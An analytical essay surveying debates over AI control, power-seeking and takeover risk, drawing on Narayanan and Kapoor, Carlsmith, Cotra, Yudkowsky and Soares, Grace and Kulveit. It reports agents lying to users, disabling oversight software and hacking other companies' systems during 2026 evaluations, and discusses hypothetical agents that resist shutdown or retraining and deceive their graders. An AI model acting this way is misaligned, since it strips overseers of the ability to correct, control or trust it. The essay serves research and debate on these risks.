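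Lee discusses an experiment by Apollo Research in which models given conflicting goals sometimes lied to users and tried to disable the software overseeing them. He argues that organisations have always employed some people who scheme, and that variants of the precautions they take against such people should limit the harm from scheming agents.

The comparison with employees has limits. The prospect of losing their job, reputation or freedom also deters most employees who could cheat, and it isn't clear that any of these losses would deter an agent. Lee's main safeguards, restricted access and independent review, don't depend on deterrence. But an agent's reviewer may not be independent. Two employees who want to defraud a company have to find each other first, whereas if a company uses one copy of a model to write its code and another to check it, both copies may have the same fault.

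A reader of Lee's article raised a more basic objection. A sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. An agent could persuade them by producing good plans so reliably that they approve whatever comes next. Lee mentions in his last paragraph that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. The reader thought he should have said so at the start, since his argument depends on that disbelief.

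### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of superintelligence and call the usual notion of it incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition that applies across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. The team that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities, published the most direct reply in 2025.

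The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a partly joking 2017 paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. But nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The AI Futures Project writes that it may similarly be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about both.

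The jumbo jet is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but not to the other claim, that no AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their newsletter that the reply had missed their argument for this second claim. The reply's argument was that evolution gave people no reason to reach the highest possible level of ability, whereas they had said that human ability comes mostly from tools. If so, better AI also makes the people using it more capable.

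How much that helps depends on the task. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They think few important activities resemble chess, and cite political forecasting and persuasion as two that don't. If an activity did come to resemble chess, the human's only role would be to approve what the AI recommended.

The comparison also assumes that people can rely on the AI that helps them. An engineer who uses one model to check another is more capable than an engineer working alone, but only if the checking model reports what it finds. So the argument still requires some alignment, although it was meant to work without it. People would need trustworthy AI for narrow jobs such as checking, but they wouldn't need every powerful system to share their values.

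### Whether control holds against far more capable systems

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In one version of their scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But they doubt that control will keep working as AI advances.

They explain why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. In his joke, a good password and some caution about strange emails will stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad, which can replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

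The *AI 2027* team then sets out three assumptions behind ordinary computer security: defenders can trust some of their tools, such as spam filters; attackers will spend far less than a government could; and the legal system will survive the attack. A hostile superintelligence could break all three. Intelligence agencies, which can't make these assumptions either, put great effort into finding out whether their own staff are loyal. The team sees alignment as the equivalent for AI, and would rather not have an enemy like Mossad in the first place.

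But besides relying on loyalty, intelligence agencies divide up their secrets so that one disloyal officer can reveal only a few, which is a form of least privilege. Mossad also has a government, a budget and thousands of staff. An agent in a sandbox starts with none of these, and the purpose of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is to keep it from acquiring them. The analogy describes a system that already has great power, so it leaves out the step of acquiring that power, which is what the two sides disagree about.

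It fits much better if capability alone can get an agent out of the sandbox, because the agent can then start gathering resources without anyone's approval, before institutions have a chance to withhold power from it.

### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft.

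They agreed that alignment was an unsolved problem, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agreed that the AI systems of 2025 should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions, so even the people most worried about takeover supported keeping power out of the agents' hands. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and early warning of any attempt to automate AI research in secret.

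The two sides disagree about strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both say that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that it won't be normal if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

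| | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI would arrive | Through a long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace | Through continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research |
| When | Not soon; for at least 50 years, people will outperform the best AI in many jobs | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Control without alignment | Other mechanisms will help manage AI's effects | Works for weaker systems, but will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
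| Who makes important decisions | People, who will still decide how to use AI | Perhaps AI eventually, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under adequate control |

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore conditional, and they accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrived in the next decade. The uncertainty also makes policy difficult, because a remedy for one risk can worsen another. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends making powerful AI widely available so that no company or government can dominate the others. It admits that this could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls, if such a thing is possible.

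### A forecast that ran into mathematics

In the joint statement, both sides also predicted that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science".

AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, a result Barak discussed in July of that year, within about eight months of the forecast. If mathematics counts as science and finding the decisive argument counts as independent discovery, the forecast was off by more than two years.

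The forecast could still hold if discovering new science "independently" means choosing a worthwhile question, designing the study and judging the value of the results. Mathematicians had chosen the conjecture and published it decades before, and anyone can check a proof. AI agents were still poor at more independent research in 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they report that in their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

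The strict reading is defensible, but most people who read the sentence in 2025 would probably have expected it to rule out what happened. The failure reflects badly on both groups as forecasters, and somewhat more so on Narayanan and Kapoor, whose timelines are much longer. It does less damage to their main argument, since refuting a conjecture doesn't give a model money or military power. They had written in September 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expected AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advanced quickly.

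### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since the incidents

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the main argument more directly. In the best-known one, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In a July talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still called the framework correct and useful, barring a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. A long essay in September was more self-critical.

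In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing AI, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, so the speed of its progress in hacking surprised them.

The first of these admissions weakens the original argument the most, because that argument relied on the long series of decisions between a new model and its effects on the world. The OpenAI agents reached another company's computers from inside a test. No customer had adopted them, so nobody outside OpenAI had a chance to refuse them or impose conditions, and OpenAI was the only institution in a position to stop them.

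Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra spending on control would achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into better controls, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes in how companies are run so that staff use those tools.

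In September 2025 they said that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. A year later they wrote that it was not a solved problem, and that people would be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic. This weaker claim is much more plausible. On this view, institutions can keep power away from agents if they decide to and pay for it, but the leading AI companies had just failed to do so with methods that already existed.

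They do claim one success, their prediction that AI's dangers would become visible gradually. The agents of 2026 were caught while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small, so society had a warning and some time to act on it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because agents that hid their actions well wouldn't appear in the record. Disclosure can also be slow. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists an announcement Google made four days after the essay appeared, which said that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Google may have known for some time before it told anyone, and a warning four months late leaves regulators and courts less time to respond.

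In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They describe alignment as one defence among many and want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become the central one. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan barely discussed that possibility in 2025, though they acknowledged in a footnote that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

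## The case that highly useful agents will seek power

The arguments for bounded agents and for institutions both treat power as something people give to AI systems or keep from them. Other researchers expect capable agents to pursue power themselves, because power helps with almost any task. An agent could do this even with an ordinary, non-malicious goal, if it had enough skill to see what stands in its way and no firm constraint against removing it.

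### From a chess robot to a trading agent

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where "drives" are tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about shutdown, although very smart people still argued against it.

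The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists five means that Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, improving their thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

Suppose an owner tells a trading agent only to raise returns. The agent earns nothing after a shutdown, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to avoid being retrained to prefer safer shares, because that would probably lower the returns it now aims to raise. More computing power would improve its forecasts and more capital would multiply its profits, so it has a reason to seek both. The owner would welcome capital gained by trading well, but the agent could also raise returns by breaking into a rival's computers or planting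 false news, and the instruction doesn't rule these out.

An agent may have a reason to evade shutdown and still not try. Suppose it earns $1,000 a month and its owner plans to switch it off in a month. If it complies, it earns $1,000. If it tries to evade the shutdown and succeeds, it runs for 24 months and earns $24,000. If it fails, the owner switches it off immediately and it earns nothing. With a probability of success *p*, evasion has an expected return of $24,000 × *p*, which is more than $1,000 whenever *p* is above 1/24, or about 4%. An agent that counts only this month's returns gains nothing by evading shutdown, whatever its chances. An agent that cares about obeying its owner as well as money would need a better chance than 4%, and if it cared enough about obeying, it wouldn't try even if it were certain to succeed.

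The example shows why Drexler relies on tasks with an end date and a fixed budget. Bostrom's partial answer is that an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, since some doubt would always remain and it would have no other use for the resources. But it would stop if further checking meant giving up something it valued. A modest goal therefore isn't quite enough to make an agent bounded, and its designers also have to limit its effort.

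Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. The system is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into extra computers or resisting its removal from the grid. Training might produce systems that never consider such plans. He suspects this would be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to understand that gaining power would help it and consistently ignore this.

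A common objection is that most people don't seem especially hungry for power, even though they plan and understand the world. One reply is that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the chances of success are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people's restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get, and a much more capable agent might find it easy.

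### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the case for concern into six premises so that people could argue about each one separately. The premises are about what he calls APS systems. Such a system has *advanced* capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It *plans*, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. It also has *strategic* awareness, meaning it can use its model to predict what would happen if it gained computing power or if people tried to turn it off.

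AlphaGo plans, but only within the game of Go. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 also lacked strategic awareness, so a robotaxi could be extremely useful without being the kind of system he worried about.

Each probability in the table assumes the premises above it are true. The last column shows where people in this dispute tend to disagree.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Who tends to reject it |
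|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | People who expect slow progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Drexler, who expects services to do the work |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Barak, who sees mostly bounded misalignment |
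| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to withhold authority |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | Narayanan and Kapoor; Barak and Edelman, who expect people with AI to hold their own |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | People who think AI systems would create a good future |

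An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. It doesn't have to kill everyone.

Carlsmith gave the third premise one of his two lowest probabilities. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. However, a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with this. He also expected testing to expose many bad systems. But a system might hide its aims, or be so profitable that a company used it despite doubts about it.

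If the third premise is true, the fourth is more likely, because somebody will be tempted to deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith still left a 35% chance that people would respond to earlier, smaller failures in time. The fifth premise requires a much larger disaster than the fourth, which requires only a trillion dollars in damage. That is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, and humanity could recover from it.

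In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Where usefulness enters

Usefulness matters mainly to the second premise. Carlsmith argues that running a business, a scientific experiment or a military campaign requires choosing actions for their likely results, and that an AI system that can't do this will be much less useful. Companies might also end up with planning agents because building them is the cheapest way to get the work done, or because any sufficiently sophisticated system learns to plan without being designed to. He compares this to a world in which the only cheap wood is flammable, so people buy flammable tables even though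 they don't want them to be flammable.

He qualifies this argument by noting that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task from the ones humans use. He also takes up Drexler's idea of splitting the work among specialised systems. One system could generate business plans, another could predict their earnings and a third could check whether they are legal. None of them would have the goal of running the company, but together they would plan strategically. Dividing the work would also give people places to step in and check it, so I think it reduces the risk even if the whole still counts as an APS system.

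If the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four multiply to 9.9%, which is a rough estimate of the chance that useful agents lead to takeover. So in 2021 he thought that even a world with affordable APS systems and strong incentives to build them probably wouldn't suffer this kind of catastrophe by 2070. The figure should be somewhat higher if the systems arrive early, because there would be more years in which things could go wrong. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that plan and work for days, so the first two premises looked much more likely to be true than they had in 2021. Most of the disagreement had moved to the third, fourth and fifth.

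The fourth and fifth also depend on how people respond to warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the failures of 2026 were visible before they did serious harm. Carlsmith expected such warnings, but thought relying on them would be overoptimistic. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. Some companies may also carry on despite the warnings, which he compares to climate change, a problem governments have known about for decades.

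### Graders who reward looking good

Carlsmith's third premise needs an explanation of why ordinary training would produce agents that seek power. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, offered one in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, on a huge variety of tasks, from software development to forecasting. People and automatic measures grade the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high grades.

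This makes Alex good at planning and gives it a broad understanding of the world, including its own situation. It learns that it is an AI model, how Magma trains it and what its graders are like. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this situational awareness, which includes knowing whether it is in training or in real use, as a precondition for dangerous power-seeking.

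But graders make mistakes. Someone grading a trading agent's monthly report, for example, may prefer a confident explanation of the profits to an honest admission that they were mostly luck. An agent that tells such a grader what they want to hear scores higher than an honest one. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Alex does good work and appears safe whenever that earns the best grade, and it deceives people when deception earns a better one.

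While Magma keeps Alex in the lab, the damage is limited. Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands of copies or more to do research, some of which makes Alex faster and more capable. Soon people can't follow the work, so they grade it by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising. At some point, the surest way for Alex to get high rewards is to take control of whatever determines them. It could seize the data centre that records its scores, coerce the people who enter them, or mislead those people about what is happening.

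Cotra doesn't assume that Alex cares about reward itself. It may have picked up other motives, much as evolution selected people for having descendants and they ended up wanting friendship and prestige. But most such motives would also be easier to satisfy without Magma in charge. Cotra argues that training wouldn't particularly favour a sincere wish to help people. A helpful Alex would still have had to deceive its graders to get the best scores, so it would have behaved the same in training as an Alex with quite different aims.

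I think this is the weakest step. It works only if deception scores higher than honesty often enough for training to favour it. If graders make few mistakes, an honest system scores almost as well, and honesty may be easier to learn than modelling each grader. Barak's "bounded misalignment" also fits the first half of her story much better than the second, because a model that cheats to get a good grade on its current task isn't necessarily waiting for a chance to seize control.

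Still, better models don't automatically remove the danger in this argument. Many AI failures happen because a system handles a new situation badly, and those usually become rarer as models improve. But Alex takes over because it handles the new situation well and keeps doing what training rewarded. Punishing a failed attempt may only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

She concludes that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training is enough to produce models that can do advanced research by themselves, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She adopted the first and third to see what would happen without special effort, and didn't claim they were true. The title is a fair summary of the argument, but people who quote it as an unconditional forecast leave out its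 opening condition, "Without specific countermeasures".

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their explanation from the fact that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what most of those numbers do. They think that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also produces something that works like wanting, and that what it ends up wanting will be only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because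 sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy.

A superintelligence with strange goals would have reason to act against people even if it didn't hate them, because they would be using resources it could use for something else, and they might switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one can predict exactly how it would win, but they don't think this matters. Someone who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves either, but can be very confident of losing.

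Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity gets only one real attempt. Researchers can test their methods on weaker systems, but the methods then have to work on the first system that could kill everyone, and nobody can learn from a failure at that point. They therefore want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

The analogy with evolution overlooks a difference that Carlsmith had noted in a similar comparison. Chimpanzees did not steer the process that produced humans, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI. That control may not be enough, but developers can inspect a model, change its training and try again, and evolution did none of these things.

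They differ most from more optimistic researchers on the claim about a single attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, makes much the same case as the book. One commenter on the essay thought that if AI spent three years close to human level but not yet clearly superintelligent, the outcome would be much harder to analyse and takeover would be about three times less likely.

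Experience with weaker models is useful only if the lessons carry over to stronger ones. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. That gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to distrust the good results so far, but it doesn't justify near certainty of the worst outcome, and I don't think the book's analogies do either.

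### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, who takes the danger seriously, gives the most useful list of objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She breaks the case into three claims: superhuman AI will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and such systems will then be able to take control of the future from people. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* finds all three likely, but agrees that the overall assessment would change if any one of them were false.

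Grace first challenges the word "goal". An agent that perfectly maximises some quantity has a reason to control everything that affects that quantity. But no physical system can do the calculations this requires, so every real agent falls short. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees. An AI system that makes Walmart profitable might plan and forecast very well but still behave like an ordinary businessperson, rather than search for every possible route to higher profits, because its designers built it that way.

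Omohundro expected such systems to move towards the dangerous end because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* he describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving in circles. A system that can modify itself has a reason to repair such preferences. Grace replies that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that a repair may not help. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

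She also doubts that customers want relentless agents. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximising agents cause nasty surprises, companies have a commercial reason to build agents that are much less relentless.

A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, another posting of her essay, answered that the rewards for outcompeting everyone else are so large that somebody will try to build self-improving AI systems. I think Carlsmith has a better reply, because he avoids assuming that agents maximise anything. His argument requires only systems that plan well enough for people to predict their behaviour from their objectives, and an AI that imitates a businessperson very well might qualify. But the less consistently an agent pursues its objective, the less confident anyone can be that it will take an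 opportunity to gain power.

Grace also disputes the idea that slightly wrong values lead to disaster. People's values differ, she argues, and most people could live with a future shaped by somebody else's. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI system that has learned from photographs almost never does. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, its values may be close enough to ours to avoid disaster.

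The comparison is good evidence that AI can *learn about* human values. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer something similar, that models trained on human writing now understand those values fairly innately. But Cotra's Alex also understands human values, and uses that understanding to deceive its graders. Nobody can yet look at a model and reliably see what it is aiming for, the way anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose. Grace acknowledges this exception. If training produces a system that only pretends to share the intended values, its real values could be almost anything.

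She also points out that an agent has little reason to transform the world unless it cares about the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess-playing. The shutdown example depended on the same condition, and this is the most important objection for agents at work. A company can give an agent a job that ends on Friday, but experiments are needed to show whether months of training on long jobs leave the agent with a longer-lasting goal.

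In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the case avoids them. They're probably right that one can restate the case to avoid each objection, but her objections still show that it depends on how determined the agents are, how far their values are from ours, and how long they plan ahead. Nobody had measured any of these well in 2022.

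### What experts' percentages can show

Researchers often summarise their view of all these steps as a single probability. Transformer reports three of the estimates below. Hubinger's comes from *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware, and Coxon's comes from Veiga.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | More than 10% |
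| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | January 2026 | AI-caused human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment | Unspecified | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
| Dario Amodei, of Anthropic | By early 2026 | Things going "really, really badly" | Unspecified | 25% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research | By early 2026 | Existential risk from misalignment, if there is political will and heavy investment in safety | Unspecified | 7% |
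| Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic | September 2026 | AI killing all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic | September 2026 | AI-caused human extinction | Within a decade | 10% |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that leave most people alive, and extinction could come from people misusing AI as well as from agents seeking power. Greenblatt's figure assumes a level of effort the world may not make. Veiga reports no consensus on how likely any of these scenarios is.

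None of the figures is a measured frequency, either, and nobody can check an estimate of human extinction the way an insurer can check a 5% estimate of house fires against thousands of houses. The people who give estimates are also an unusual group. Carlsmith admitted that he and the people he discussed AI with most were heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expected this to distort his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct.

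The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. Six premises at 80% each give a product of 26%, and at 90% each they give 53%, so people who are reluctant to say 95% about anything will get a low answer just by adding premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's approach also biases estimates downwards because it asks how a catastrophe would happen, when one could equally ask what must go right for people to be safe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the same point by observing that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one. Carlsmith accepts that long arguments can mislead in this way, but replies that a short one can hide how many things have to happen.

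The estimates are more informative when people explain why they changed them. Dalrymple lowered his partly because current models were better aligned than he had anticipated, and partly because he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted AI to oversee stronger systems. People can test both reasons. A breakdown like Carlsmith's also lets two people with different totals see which premise they disagree on.

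The numbers don't have to be precise to matter for policy. Transformer notes that even Dalrymple's lower figure, a 5% chance of everyone dying, would be higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

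## The case that control is lost through delegation, without a revolt

People could lose control to AI agents that do as they are told, by giving them so much of society's work that nobody can take it back. Each decision to delegate might be sensible on its own, and the danger would come from their combined effect. Unlike predictions of power-seeking, this argument doesn't depend on agents having aims that their users didn't intend.

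### Optimising what people can measure

Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this idea in *What failure looks like*. His account of an AI catastrophe has two parts, the first of which is about measurement. He thought such a catastrophe would probably not involve a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between police reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between an investor increasing their wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources.

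Institutions already tend to favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency, because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the score. Christiano's main example is profit, a rough measure of the value a company gives its customers. A company that gets better at raising profit may at first make better products, but he expects it will eventually mostly manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal.

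Christiano thinks people would notice the problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses, and that this would work for a while. But as the systems became more complex, correcting them would become too hard for human reasoning. People would then hand the correction to AI too, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. By then, millions of systems whose targets depend on the existing arrangement would oppose any large reform. People would still talk about the future they wanted, but with little effect.

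Companies have corrected this kind of error before. YouTube's recommendation system first maximised clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback too. But its engineers could still understand the problem, and the company had its own reasons to fix it. Christiano's story requires the job of correcting AI to grow faster than people's ability to do it, even with AI's help, which is possible but which he mostly assumes.

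### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

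In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and people have money for coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer get most of their spending power from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

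Earlier machines also replaced workers, who moved to jobs the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do the new jobs too. A company can copy a trained agent for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers also have to follow wage and safety laws when they hire people, but not when they use agents. And once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which increases the need to automate it.

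Workers may get no early warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of the transition and then collapse before AI can do every task. While wages are rising, workers might see little reason to object.

Governments depend on people's cooperation as well as their taxes. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. Automated surveillance and weapons could make a government much less dependent on this cooperation, and AI could draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow. A government might adopt these systems simply because rival states were doing so.

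The argument about culture is that AI could help harmful ideas spread. Until now, every ideology has needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit because they can produce, recommend and respond to ideas themselves. They could also test messages on people much faster than people learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily imitate it. But people did most of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the personality. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through the internet,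 but it is weak evidence that culture could escape people's influence.

The three systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues think all of this can happen without a plot by AI systems, if companies, governments and individuals just keep choosing whatever works better for them at the time.

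### A state that no longer needs its workers

People could become richer and less powerful at the same time, as the example below shows. Its figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year at constant prices. In the example, the government taxes all wages and profits at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits of AI firms | 0 | 2,400 |
| Other profits | 400 | 300 |
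| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share of revenue from AI firms | 0% | 80% |
| Government payments to citizens | 0 | 400 |
| Wages after tax plus payments | 420 | 610 |

Leaving aside income from shares, citizens have 45% more to spend than before. Most of them would probably call the change a success.

Suppose the government does something citizens hate, such as banning protests, and every worker goes on strike for a year. Before the change, the government would lose the 180 billion it collects from wages and most of its other revenue, because companies can't produce much without workers, so it would have to negotiate. After the change, it would lose 90 billion from wages and perhaps some of the 90 billion from other profits. But it could save 400 billion by stopping the payments, which make up about two-thirds of what citizens live on, so the strike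 would hurt the strikers far more than the government.

The government also has less financial reason to invest in people. Suppose a university system costs 15 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. Before the change, it brings in 18 billion in extra tax and pays for itself. Afterwards, it brings in only 9 billion. A government that cares about its citizens may still fund the universities, but it no longer has a financial reason to. A few AI firms now provide the government with 720 billion, so a minister would listen immediately if they threatened to leave the country.

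Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Its example shows that strong institutions can survive a large oil income, but nobody has yet tested whether they could survive if the state hardly needed its people.

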